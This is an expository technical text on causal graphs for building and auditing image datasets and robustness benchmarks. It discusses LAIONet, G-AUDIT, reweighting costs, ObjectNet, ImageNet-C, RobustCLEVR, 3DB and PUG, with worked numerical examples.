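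LAIONet contains 822,000 images from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images with accompanying text, and covers 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. An image qualified for a category if its text contained a name for the category and was similar enough to the category's dictionary definition. Comparing the text with the definition kept images of the Puma brand out of the category for cougars, which are also called pumas.

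Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet. The new images did not seem harder in general, since CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, had nearly the same accuracy on both datasets. But in almost two-thirds of the categories, the LAIONet images resembled one another significantly less than the ImageNet ones did, and the ImageNet models did worse in the more varied categories.

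Shirali and Hardt explain this with two graphs. In both, the category $Y$ causes the image $X$ and the text $T$. In LAIONet, only the text affects selection $S$, so

$$P(X \mid T, S=1) = P(X \mid T)$$

and selection reveals nothing about the image beyond what the text does. ImageNet's graph also has an arrow $X \to S$, because annotators looked at the pictures. If they tended to reject unusual chairs, the remaining chairs would look more alike.

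Three further comparisons support the extra arrow:

- ImageNetV2, a later replication of ImageNet's test set, has versions with different levels of agreement among annotators. Where the average share of annotators who accepted an image was 73%, the images were more varied and more like LAIONet than where it was 93%.
- Other researchers had recovered the original text for about a third of ImageNet's images. Some of these texts matched many other categories better than the one assigned, so text alone can't explain the selection.
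- Shirali and Hardt searched LAION for the closest match to each recovered text. The images they found were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of the categories.

However, LAION's creators had already used CLIP to discard images that did not match their text well. The images therefore influenced selection in LAION too, which the graph for LAIONet omits. This filter may also have favoured images that are easy for CLIP to classify, which weakens the evidence that LAIONet is no harder. The comparison is probably best understood as one between strong and weak selection by image. It still suggests that accuracy on ImageNet overstates how well a model will do on unscreened photographs.

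### Auditing a dataset automatically

When a dataset does come with records, a program can help decide which attributes to investigate first. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak et al., 2025) introduces G-AUDIT, which gives each attribute two scores. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label, adjusted for chance. Detectability measures how well a separate network can predict the attribute from the image. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high, since a model can't use the hospital to predict the label if nothing in the image reveals which hospital it came from.

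How to measure detectability depends on whether the label causes the image or the reverse. If the disease causes the image, a network might predict old age from a cancer that is common among older patients, so Drenkow and colleagues train separate networks for each label. They train one network on all the images if annotators produce the label from the image, because the label is then a collider.

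They applied the method to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions, with the task of telling malignant lesions from benign ones:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
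| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest attributes describe the images rather than the patients. The original height and width remained detectable even though the researchers had resized all the images to the same size. The researchers suggest that these attributes are proxies for the camera or the clinic, which would indicate a path like the ones between scanner and pneumonia.

A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret, so Drenkow and colleagues also estimated how much such a shortcut could harm a model's performance. They added an artificial mark to the images, varied how closely it was associated with the label in training, and tested the models on images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. When the mark's utility matched that of the riskiest real attributes, the AUC for detecting malignant lesions fell by about 0.2. This is a rough upper limit, because the mark was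 fully visible and the test completely reversed its association with the label.

The scores can't show whether an association is legitimate, so someone with medical knowledge still has to draw the paths. A utility of zero for skin colour also doesn't show that a model will work equally well on all skin. For example, images of dark skin could be rare in the dataset or labelled less accurately.

G-AUDIT also can't assess an attribute that nobody recorded. For the skin images, the researchers left out any image with missing attribute values, but missing values can be informative. When they audited intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were indicators that a measurement, such as temperature, was missing.

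## Planning a data collection from the graph

A team that collects its own images can record attributes that existing datasets lack, and can often stop a nuisance factor from becoming associated with the label. The table lists five ways to do this, each written as an operation on the causal graph. $Y$ is the class of bird (waterbird or landbird), and $A$ is the background (water or land).

| Operation | Effect on the graph | Main cost |
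|---|---|---|
| Assign $A$ at random | Deletes every arrow into $A$ | Somebody has to control the scene |
| Cross $A$ with $Y$, collecting a fixed number of images of each combination | Adds a selection rule that cancels the association between $A$ and $Y$ | Rare combinations take long to find |
| Collect at several sites | Adds a site variable with an arrow to $A$ | Travel and agreements, and the site may become a confounder |
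| Record $A$ and its causes | Changes no arrows, but makes a later correction possible | Storage, annotation and privacy |
| Reweight existing images | Changes no arrows, but imitates a dataset with a different $P(A \mid Y)$ | A smaller effective sample |

Random assignment is the strongest method because it also removes the influence of causes that nobody thought of. A team that only crosses the factors might search for 250 pictures of each combination and find that most waterbirds on land are nesting birds, photographed from far away. Class and background are then unrelated, but among waterbirds the background is still correlated with distance. Random assignment to backgrounds is easy with household objects but impossible with wild birds.

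Each added factor also multiplies the number of images that crossing requires. Ten classes, four backgrounds, three viewpoints and two kinds of light make 240 combinations, or 6,000 images at 25 per combination. If the team assigns each factor's value at random instead, it can leave many combinations empty and still estimate each factor's average effect.

Adding sites weakens an association but may not remove it. If two sites supply equal numbers of images, and 95% of birds are on their usual background at one site and 60% at the other, a rule that uses only the background still gets 77.5% of the pooled images right. Training methods that compare domains can use the difference between the sites. But each site should supply every class, since otherwise the site itself predicts the label.

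### Matching the operation to the cause

When the label causes the nuisance factor, crossing the two is usually enough, because the arrow $Y \to A$ creates their association. Random assignment may be impossible here. For example, a hospital can't take standing X-rays of patients who are too ill to stand, but it can look for bedside X-rays of people without the disease, such as patients with a broken leg.

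The right operation for a confounder depends on what the common cause affects. If one hospital has both sicker patients and an older scanner, the team can cross illness with scanner by collecting equal shares of ill and healthy patients from each hospital. If the common cause affects the labelling, however, crossing makes things worse. In the earlier example, two clinics have similar patients, but the clinic with the old scanner labels every lung shadow as disease and the other labels only large shadows. Large shadows appear in a third of the images from each scanner. If the team balances the labels, so that half the images from each scanner are labelled "disease", large shadows appear in 25% of the old scanner's images and 50% of the new one's. This creates an association between scanner and shadow size, and small shadows still have different labels in the two clinics. The team should instead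 have one group of annotators label all the images by the same rule, which deletes the arrow from clinic to label.

Avoiding selection bias requires changing the rule for including images, for example by drawing them at random from all those taken. Assigning a nuisance factor at random doesn't prevent this bias if somebody later discards images for reasons that depend on both the factor and the label.

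### What reweighting costs

Consider 1,000 images of birds, with the two classes equally common and 95% of each class on its usual background:

| | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 475 | 25 |
| Landbirds | 25 | 475 |

A rule that labels an image "waterbird" whenever the background is water is right on 950 of the 1,000 images, or 95%. With 250 images of each combination of bird and background, it would be right on 50%, the same as guessing.

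Reweighting makes each combination count as if it had 250 images. The weights are $250/475 \approx 0.526$ for birds on their usual background and $250/25 = 10$ for the others. Class and background are unrelated in the weighted data, but the results are much less precise. If the result for each image has variance $\sigma^2$, a weighted average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$, compared with $\sigma^2/n$ for a plain average of $n$ images. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

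$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{950 \times 0.526^2 + 50 \times 10^2} \approx \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{5{,}263} \approx 190$$

So 1,000 reweighted images give about as precise an estimate of accuracy as 190 balanced ones. The table compares the alternatives for a classifier that is right on 80% of the images in every combination.

| Plan | Images used | Effective sample | Standard error of accuracy |
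|---|---|---|---|
| Discard images until each combination has 25 | 100 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| Reweight all the images | 1,000 | 190 | 2.9 points |
| Add 75 images of each rare combination, then reweight | 1,150 | 661 | 1.6 points |
| Collect 250 images of each combination | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |

Adding 150 well-chosen images of rare combinations more than triples the effective sample, to 661. Reaching 661 by collecting images in the original proportions would take roughly 2,480 more images, so the targeted search is cheaper if an image of a rare combination costs less than about 16.5 times as much as an ordinary one. Reaching an effective sample of 1,000 in the original proportions would take about 5,263 images in total.

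Reweighting also can't add variety to the data. The 50 birds on unusual backgrounds carry half the total weight, so one wrong label among them counts as much as 19 wrong labels elsewhere. A network that memorised those 50 birds could do well on the weighted training loss without learning to ignore water. Reweighting can't make up for a combination of bird and background that is missing from the dataset.

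Average accuracy on a balanced set of images doesn't measure how often a model will fail in use, but a team can calculate this if it knows the proportions of usual and unusual backgrounds in use. A model that is 95% accurate on usual backgrounds and 60% accurate on unusual ones averages 77.5% on the balanced set, but 93.25% where 95% of the birds are on their usual background.

### ObjectNet

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) collected a large set of real photographs with randomly assigned backgrounds, viewpoints and rotations. They hired people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to photograph household objects at home. A phone app offered each worker ten kinds of object, and the worker picked one they had. The app then chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, and showed an animated box in the position the object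 should take. It didn't show example photographs because they might have led workers to choose objects that looked alike.

The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the researchers kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object. Each photograph took about a minute and a half, and workers were paid an average of $10 an hour, so a photograph cost about 25 cents, or 48 cents for each one kept, not counting the cost of building the app and checking the results. The 313 kinds of object, four rooms, three angles and 50 rotations make 187,800 combinations, so most combinations have no photograph.

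Six classifiers from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet for the 113 kinds of object that the datasets share. ResNet-152 got 29% right. In a preliminary test, seven annotators identified about 95% of the objects correctly.

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the random backgrounds, viewpoints and rotations. For each kind of object, they ranked the rooms, angles and rotations by accuracy and then averaged over objects. The best and worst settings differed by about 15 percentage points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. These figures probably overstate the effects, because ranking produces a gap even when a factor has no effect. With about 41 photographs per room and a true accuracy of 29% in each, chance alone would put the best of four rooms roughly 14 points above the worst. Chance produces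 a smaller gap for objects that a classifier nearly always gets right or wrong.

The design also had no comparison group. Random assignment lets researchers compare kitchens with bedrooms within ObjectNet, but ObjectNet also differs from ImageNet in its cameras, clutter and choice of objects. If the same workers had also taken one photograph of each object however they liked, the difference between the two sets would have measured the effect of the instructions.

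*Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) argues that clutter explains part of the drop. ImageNet pictures mostly show a single object, while ObjectNet pictures often show several, and a classifier may name the wrong one. Borji drew boxes around the target objects in 18,574 photographs and gave the classifiers only what was inside. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than the published figures, and 20 to 30 points higher than when he ran the same classifiers on whole pictures with his own code. For bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. A large gap to ImageNet remained, so Borji still considers ObjectNet a hard test. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also reports a solid improvement from cropping. Because cropping removes clutter, removes background and enlarges the object at the same time, we can't tell from these results which of the three changes matters most.

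The phones used to take ObjectNet's pictures also affected accuracy. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) reports that classifiers did far better when they zoomed in on the centre of the pictures than near the edges, with a gap of about 23 points between the centre and the worst position. The paper attributes this to the elongated shape of phone pictures. Enlarging the pictures and cropping to the centre raised the accuracy of nearly all the models tested, so some of the apparent progress on ObjectNet may come from better cropping.

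An experiment by Barbu and colleagues suggests that unfamiliar-looking photographs don't fully explain the drop. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet images per shared object class, and accuracy rose from 29% to 39%. Even with 64 images per class, it reached only 50%. In an earlier study of 11 other datasets, training on eight images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points.

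Newer models have closed most of the gap. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares five image encoders, the parts of larger models that process pictures, without training them for either test. They scored 73.0% to 82.2% on ObjectNet, between 1.6 and 7.4 points below their scores on ImageNet. The 2019 figures covered only the kinds of object that the two datasets share, so the comparison with them is not exact. Barbu and colleagues had argued that larger datasets would not be enough, but models have since improved greatly without any training set built like ObjectNet. Randomized backgrounds remain useful for measuring the effect of a background, even if they no longer make a test especially hard.

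### How a quality filter creates an association

Barbu and colleagues randomized the instructions, but not everything that happened afterwards. Some objects won't balance on one edge, so the actual rotations still depend on the kind of object. They also discarded about 48% of the photographs, mostly because workers had photographed a screen or because many workers shared one location. They told the people checking the photographs to reject only clear violations, to avoid favouring objects that are easy to recognise.

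A stricter filter could have undone the randomization. For example, a dataset might have 500 pictures of waterbirds and 500 of landbirds, with half of each in dim light, so that light and class are unrelated. If checkers deleted every picture in which they couldn't recognise the bird, they might keep all the bright pictures, but only 80% of the dim pictures of waterbirds, which are large and pale, and 20% of those of landbirds, which are small and brown.

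| | Bright pictures kept | Dim pictures kept |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 250 of 250 | 200 of 250 |
| Landbirds | 250 of 250 | 50 of 250 |

Of the dim pictures that remain, 80% show waterbirds. Guessing "waterbird" in dim light and "landbird" in bright light was right half the time before the filter and is now right for 450 of 750 pictures, or 60%. The decision to keep a picture is a collider, as it was with the wildlife picture editor.

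Weights of 1.25 for the remaining dim waterbird pictures and 5 for the remaining dim landbird pictures would restore the original proportions, with an effective sample of about 485. But the 50 remaining dim landbird pictures are the ones that people could recognise, and extra weight doesn't make them resemble the 200 that people couldn't. It is better to keep the rejected pictures in a separate folder with the reason for each rejection. If the team must discard some for good, it can use a rule that depends only on light, such as a minimum light-meter reading. The dataset then covers a narrower range of light, but light and class stay unrelated within that range.

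### Drawing the graph before collecting

Garcea, Morra and Lamberti (2021), in *On the Use of Causal Models to Build Better Datasets*, propose that teams draw the graph before they train anything. In their procedure, teams first describe how people collected, labelled and selected the images. They then work out whether the image causes the label, where training and test data might differ, and whether the collection was biased. Finally, they decide what to randomize or stratify.

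They applied it to a system that recognises wet roads in surveillance video. Rain or snow puts water on the road, the water affects the image, and an annotator labels the image "wet" or "dry". Camera site, time of day and season affect both the water and the image, so they are confounders. The graph suggests a different plan for each:

- **Time and season.** The cameras run all day and all year, so the team can balance these by sampling.
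- **Site.** No dataset will include every road, and Garcea and colleagues consider this the most critical factor for performance in new places.
- **Camera orientation.** It affects reflections and exposure, and altered copies of the training images can imitate other orientations.

A model can also receive a confounder such as the season as an extra input. Someone then has to record it both in training and in use, and the training images have to cover all its values. Garcea and colleagues note another weakness in their data: annotators label a road "dry" if they can't see the water. They had no sensors on the roads, and even a few would have shown how often this happened.

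Garcea and colleagues show that a team can draw such a graph for an industrial project, but they acknowledge that no experiment had yet linked the use of causal graphs in building datasets to better model performance. A convincing test would be to give two teams the same budget but only one of them a graph, then compare their models at new sites.

In *Causal Datasheet for Datasets*, Butcher, Huang and colleagues (2021) address how much data to collect. They extend the datasheet, a standard document that describes a dataset, with an estimate of how well an algorithm could learn a causal graph from the data. To get the estimate, they generate many artificial graphs with about as many variables as the real dataset, simulate data from each, and measure how much of each graph the algorithms recover. One version of the datasheet is for planning a collection, and the other is for assessing existing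 data.

They used the first version and 1,750 simulated graphs to plan a survey of sexual and reproductive health in Madhya Pradesh, India. The budget allowed 5,000 to 15,000 respondents. One measure was the share of colliders recovered, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. With 50 variables, the algorithm that missed the fewest recovered a median share of 0.97 with 5,000 respondents and 1.00 with 15,000. The more important difference was in reliability, as the spread of the middle half of the results shrank from 0.40 to 0.05. They chose about 15,000 respondents.

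The simulations assume that no confounder is missing and that the values of each variable are roughly balanced. On a standard test dataset with a known graph, the datasheet overestimated the performance of the algorithms that had done best in the simulations. The published examples also use tables of data rather than images. An imaging team that draws its own graph has less need to know whether an algorithm could learn it. But the team could still simulate data collection from its graph to see how precisely each plan would measure the effect of light or background.

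### What to record

Drenkow and colleagues list imaging factors from the environment, the sensor and later processing that a causal test might need. A practical record for each image would add the people involved:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Exposure time, aperture and ISO | Separating the effects of blur, shallow focus and noise |
| A separate measurement of the light | Adjusting for the main common cause of the camera settings |
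| Time of day, season and weather | Checking whether they affect both the scene and the light |
| Place or site | Finding differences in backgrounds, classes and labelling |
| Device, camera mode and processing | Finding differences in lenses, software and picture shape |
| Annotator, and what the annotator could see | Finding differences in labelling rules |
| Assigned and actual values of each randomized factor | Detecting instructions that people couldn't follow |
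| Selection rule, rejected images and reasons | Detecting associations created by filtering |

Keeping all this can compromise privacy, since the exact time and coordinates of a photograph can reveal where somebody lives and when they were at home. Most causal tests don't need that much detail. A random code can show which pictures come from the same place, and the hour and month can replace the exact time and date. A team can look up the weather before deleting the coordinates. Coarser records leave some confounding, though, because the light can change a great deal within an hour around sunset. The team may therefore want to keep the exact values under restricted access.

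Controlled capture is one way to obtain these records. *OOWL500* (2021) argues that pictures in poor light, from odd angles or with motion blur are hard to gather in the wild, and uses drones to photograph objects from a planned set of views. Later datasets built around capture conditions include the ImageNet-ES photographs described earlier and *SNAP* (2025), a benchmark for testing how these conditions affect basic vision tasks.

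*RoboStressBench* (2026) tests models that answer questions about pictures or locate objects in them. It combines existing photographs, new ones and artificially altered ones. Annotators can label a picture with several physical conditions that make it hard to read, and they also mark the dominant one, so an analyst can account for conditions that occur together. However, the researchers made the altered pictures specifically for conditions that are rare or hard to isolate in real photographs. Altered pictures are therefore more common for some conditions than for others, and anyone comparing conditions needs a record of each picture's source.

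## Building test images by rendering and compositing

Some conditions are too rare or dangerous to photograph often, and photographers can seldom change one condition while keeping the rest of the scene the same. Testers can instead make images by altering photographs or rendering scenes in 3D software. They then have to decide how severe each condition is, how often it occurs and which other conditions occur with it. They can record these decisions in a causal graph and its mechanisms.

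### The common-corruptions test as a graph

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test of this kind, ImageNet-C. They applied 15 corruptions at five severities to ImageNet's validation pictures:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
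- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

They name a physical cause for most of these. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, for example, and motion blur when the camera moves quickly. But the test sets the severity of the noise or blur directly, so it has no variable for light or camera movement.

The score compares a classifier $f$ with AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the share of pictures that $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

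$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Dividing by AlexNet's errors makes hard and easy corruptions more comparable. The mean ratio over the 15 corruptions was 76.7% for ResNet-50, so it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet. However, ResNet-50 also makes fewer errors on clean pictures, 23.9% against 43.5%. Suppose that under some corruption AlexNet's error averages 80% and ResNet-50's 60%. The corruption error is then 75%, but if we first subtract each network's clean error, the ratio is $36.1/36.5$, or 99%. On this relative measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that robustness declined slightly from AlexNet to ResNet.

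In their paper on audits, Drenkow and colleagues draw the test as a graph with no arrows between the corruptions. The missing arrows mean that the severity of the blur doesn't depend on the severity of the noise. They don't mean that blur and noise never occur together. If blur, noise and fog each appeared in half of all images, independently, an eighth of the images would have all three. ImageNet-C excludes such images because it is a series of interventions like $do(\text{blur}=3, \text{noise}=0, \text{fog}=0)$. Its results may therefore be a poor guide even to a place where the corruptions are unrelated. (There is one small exception to the rule of one corruption at a time: the researchers saved every altered picture as a lightly compressed JPEG.)

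*SwordBench* (2026) leaves severity 5, the highest, out of its ImageNet-C tests because the corruption often hides the object. An average over all five severities therefore includes some pictures that no classifier could be expected to get right.

### Sampling and intervening

A test based on a graph can include realistic combinations of conditions and still measure the effect of each one. The procedure is:

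1. Write a mechanism for every factor, such as the probability of each noise level given the light.
2. Go through the graph from causes to effects, drawing each factor's value given the values of its parents.
3. To intervene on a factor, delete the arrows into it, fix its value, and draw the values of its effects again.
4. Produce an image from the values.
5. Do this for two values of the factor, run the vision model on both sets of images, and subtract one accuracy from the other.

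Suppose that 80% of dim scenes and 20% of bright scenes come out noisy, and that a classifier has these accuracies:

| | Little noise | Much noise |
|---|---|---|
| Bright scene | 90% | 80% |
| Dim scene | 80% | 50% |

Tested one at a time, dim light and noise each cause a loss of 10 points. Intervening on the light gives $0.2 \times 80 + 0.8 \times 50 = 56\%$ in dim scenes and $0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 80 = 88\%$ in bright ones, a loss of 32 points. The loss is larger because dim light makes noise more likely and because noise causes a larger loss in dim scenes. A test that doesn't draw the noise again in step 3 would miss part of the effect.

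A simulator can use the same scenes and random draws in both sets, so each pair of images shows a true counterfactual, at least within the simulator. A learned image generator, by contrast, has to infer the noise terms from a photograph. Pairing also makes the estimated change in accuracy more precise. Suppose dimming 1,000 scenes makes 100 correct answers wrong and 50 wrong answers correct, so that accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. The standard error of that drop is about 1.2 points. With 1,000 different scenes in each set, it would be about 1.9 points, and matching the precision of the paired design would take more than twice as many images.

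Drenkow and colleagues used this procedure to obtain true effects, so that they could check their estimates from unmanipulated data. They generated ten random graphs, each with five corruptions and a 50% chance of an arrow between any two, and made 50,000 altered ImageNet pictures per graph. They allowed only severities 0, 1 and 2 so that pictures with several corruptions would stay readable.

The ranking of corruptions depended on the graph. Applied alone, a first step of shot noise, which comes from the random arrival of light particles, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 19.0 points, more than Gaussian blur (10.6) or pixelation (12.8). In one simulated setting, shot noise lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points, less than blur (7.0) or pixelation (5.3). In another, it lowered accuracy by 13.6 points. An engineer who used the single-corruption ranking to decide what to fix might have bought a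 better sensor when a better lens would have helped more.

These random graphs do not describe real cameras, so the figures show only that interactions can change a ranking. How much the ranking changes for a particular camera depends on that camera's graph.

### Altering a photograph or rendering the scene

The fourth step, producing the image, can use either compositing or rendering. Compositing applies corruption functions to a finished photograph in the order set by the graph. It preserves the variety of real scenes and needs no 3D models, so it works with any labelled collection of photographs. But a photograph doesn't record depth, so a simple defocus function blurs a nearby bird and distant trees equally. The photograph also has its own blur, noise and compression, so the image at severity 0 is not really clean.

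Following the graph's order can also be physically wrong. If a photographer sets the ISO and the camera then chooses an exposure time, the arrow runs from ISO to exposure time, so the program adds noise before motion blur. In a real camera, movement blurs the light before the sensor adds noise. In the program's order, a blur that averages nine neighbouring pixels also reduces independent noise to a third of its original strength, so the composite looks smoother than a photograph would. The program can avoid this by using the graph to choose the severities but applying the functions in the order that the air, lens, sensor and software affect the image.

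Rendering starts from a 3D scene. Drenkow and colleagues used Blender, a free 3D program, and set its light and camera controls directly from the causal graph. The rendering engine then works out the shadows, the highlights and how blurred each object is at its distance. But somebody has to model the objects and materials, which limits the variety of scenes, and the controls may not match the camera settings they are named after. For example, a control called "exposure" may only brighten the picture, without blurring anything that moves. These tests also used the grain in quickly rendered images in place of ISO noise, but that grain has a different origin from sensor noise.

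Even so, the rendered test revealed differences that an average score would hide. Drenkow and colleagues tested six object-centric models, which divide a picture into separate objects. Two models, GNM and SPAIR, had nearly the same average overlap with the true objects, 57.8% and 57.5%, but changing the lighting had an estimated effect of 12.7 points on GNM and only 3.1 on SPAIR. The same change lowered the scores of two other models by 6.7 and 8.9 points.

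### RobustCLEVR

The same six models appear in *RobustCLEVR*, an earlier benchmark that compares independent and linked corruptions. It uses CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes with simple objects such as cubes and spheres, and eight corruptions made in Blender: blur, defocus, motion blur, gamma distortion, clouds, noise, glare and lens distortion. Blender applies them late in the rendering process, which is closer to compositing than to changing the settings of a virtual camera. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the corruptions less realistic.

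Each experiment used 10,000 scenes, which gave 80,000 corrupted images, though the results tables omit glare. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), the area shared by an object's predicted and true outlines divided by the area the two cover together. The researchers trained each model three times on clean scenes, because scores varied greatly between runs, and reported the run that did best on clean images.

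In the independent version, each image has one corruption. In the chained version, each corruption's severity depends on that of the one before, and each new corruption goes on top of the others. The order is clouds, blur, gamma, lens distortion, motion blur, defocus, noise. The table gives mIoU in percent for two of the models, from the versions that *RobustCLEVR* labels as having uniform severity:

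| Corruption | SPAIR, independent | GNM, independent | SPAIR, chained | GNM, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 61.0 | 72.9 | 61.0 |
| Clouds | 57.9 | 35.4 | 67.4 | 53.9 |
| Blur | 71.2 | 56.4 | 66.1 | 50.8 |
| Gamma | 25.2 | 45.5 | 46.8 | 53.3 |
| Lens distortion | 39.6 | 43.1 | 41.9 | 51.2 |
| Motion blur | 47.0 | 40.1 | 36.7 | 47.0 |
| Defocus | 69.9 | 54.5 | 36.1 | 45.6 |
| Noise | 72.1 | 58.0 | 37.0 | 44.7 |

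With independent corruptions, SPAIR is 7 points better than GNM under motion blur, but in the chain GNM is 10 points better. Most of that lead comes from the other corruptions in the chained images, which are clouds, blur, gamma distortion and lens distortion. SPAIR is very sensitive to gamma, and GNM had already overtaken it at the gamma step. Adding motion blur then lowered SPAIR's score by 5.2 points and GNM's by 4.1, which widened the gap by only about one point. The reversal therefore doesn't show that GNM handles motion blur better when other corruptions are present.

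To measure the effect of motion blur in the chain, a tester would compare two sets of finished images, one with $do(\text{motion blur}=0)$ and one with the blur set to a positive value, resampling the later corruptions in both. *RobustCLEVR* reports the score after each step, which shows how damage accumulates but doesn't separate its causes.

The two versions differ in the severity of the corruptions as well as the links between them. According to the published equations for the chain, only a quarter of its images have any clouds, which probably explains why clouds did less harm there. Lens distortion can be up to five times as strong as in the independent version, while the maximum distance setting for motion blur is only half as large. Shuffling each corruption's severities among the images would make the comparison cleaner, because it removes the links but leaves every severity as common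 as before.

The same problem affects the comparison between uniform and long-tailed severities. The researchers replaced most of the uniform distributions with half-normal ones, in which small values are the most common but very large ones can occur. They attribute the lower scores for lens distortion and motion blur to the long tail. However, the two distributions have different scales. The uniform version draws the lens-distortion setting from 0 to 0.1, while the long-tailed version uses a half-normal parameter of 0.3. If that parameter is the usual scale, about 74% of the long-tailed values exceed the uniform maximum for lens distortion, and about 62% do for motion blur. Most of the distortions would then be stronger, which may explain the lower scores better than a few extreme cases do.

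Still, the choice of severities clearly affects the ranking. In the chain with long-tailed severities, GNM's lead under motion blur shrinks to about 2 points, and after the final step the two models tie at 47.1%. *RobustCLEVR* doesn't claim that its mechanisms match a real camera, and some clearly don't, such as making lens distortion depend on gamma. A camera maker therefore can't use its results to choose a model, though they can show that the assumed graph and severities affect which model performs better.

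### Did training on corrupted images make the models less robust?

As described earlier, most models in *RobustCLEVR* scored lower after training on a mixed set, in which each corruption made up 1% of the images, than after training on clean scenes alone. The table gives results for all six models, with mIoU between 0 and 1 and long-tailed test severities:

| Model | Clean test, clean training | Clean test, mixed training | Gamma test, clean training | Gamma test, mixed training |
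|---|---|---|---|---|
| IODINE | 0.647 | 0.288 | 0.275 | 0.290 |
| SPACE | 0.123 | 0.732 | 0.123 | 0.617 |
| SPAIR | 0.716 | 0.708 | 0.290 | 0.624 |
| GNM | 0.550 | 0.543 | 0.493 | 0.367 |
| GENESISv2 | 0.225 | 0.194 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| EfficientMORL | 0.411 | 0.197 | 0.204 | 0.219 |

IODINE's performance gap between clean and gamma-distorted images disappeared because the model now did badly on both, whereas a loss of robustness would normally widen the gap. A shortage of clean images, the researchers' possible explanation, seems unlikely to account for such a large fall, because at least 92% of the scenes in the mixed set were still clean.

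SPACE's training run on clean images probably failed, since the model scored exactly 0.123 on clean images and under all seven reported corruptions. SPACE can learn from clean scenes, because the best of three models trained on them in the earlier experiments scored about 0.51 on clean images.

Unstable training may explain these results better than a loss of robustness, though this is only an inference. Even with clean training, EfficientMORL scored 0.411 here but 0.185 in the earlier experiments, and GENESISv2 scored 0.225 here but 0.389 earlier. Different training scenes may explain part of these differences, but they are about as large as some that the researchers attribute to corrupted images.

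The two models with stable clean scores, SPAIR and GNM, are more informative. Under gamma distortion, mixed training raised SPAIR's score from 0.290 to 0.624 but lowered GNM's from 0.493 to 0.367. Running each condition several times and reporting every result would show whether either change is reliable.

### Rendered tests of pose, background and light

Other rendered tests focus on the scene rather than the corruptions. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) describe a Blender-based program in which a tester picks 3D objects and surroundings and sets controls such as pose, zoom, background and texture. The program searches combinations of settings and records where the vision model fails. They tried it on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with objects from 16 ImageNet classes.

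Average accuracy varied widely with the background. It was a fifth as high against a grey pier as against a factory yard. Across 408 backgrounds, the classifier recognised a coffee mug best against skies, fields and mountains and worst indoors and in cities, although mugs are usually indoors. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that clutter matters more here than whether the background is typical for a mug, since accuracy was lower against backgrounds with more edges.

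They also found failures that appear only when certain factors are combined. The classifier generally recognised an orange at double zoom, but it failed at that zoom in one well-lit mountain scene. A test that varied zoom and background separately could have missed this.

Accuracy fell when the inside of the mug was visible, which suggested that the classifier relied on seeing coffee. To test this, the mug was filled with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee while the viewpoint stayed fixed. The prediction stayed the same across all the liquids for only 20.7% of viewpoints, and the classifier was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. This intervention on a single variable would be tedious with real mugs, and existing photographs that differ only in the liquid would be almost impossible to find.

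*PUG* (2023) is a family of datasets made with Unreal Engine, a video-game engine. One of them, PUG: Animals, has 215,040 images, covering every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles. If a classifier recognises an elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum, the background must be the cause.

PUG: ImageNet varies one factor at a time for 724 objects, which takes 122 images per object. Crossing all its factors would take about 6.6 billion images. Rendering them at the reported speed, one second per image on each of 64 graphics processors, would take more than three years. Varying one factor at a time covers more factors but can't reveal the effect of a combination, such as the orange's zoom and background.

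The table gives the average accuracy of four models over all values of each factor:

| Model | Original ImageNet | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 35.7% | 27.0% | 29.5% | 13.6% |
| ViT-Large | 85.8% | 46.4% | 42.9% | 34.6% | 8.9% |
| Swin | 83.6% | 52.9% | 40.1% | 42.0% | 19.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 50.6% | 41.1% | 33.0% | 4.3% |

All 11 models in the comparison did worst when the light varied. Accuracy on ImageNet was not significantly related to robustness on the rendered pictures. These figures are averages rather than causal effects, because they don't subtract the accuracy at a normal setting. If some of the seven light levels left too little of the object visible, part of the drop in accuracy was unavoidable.

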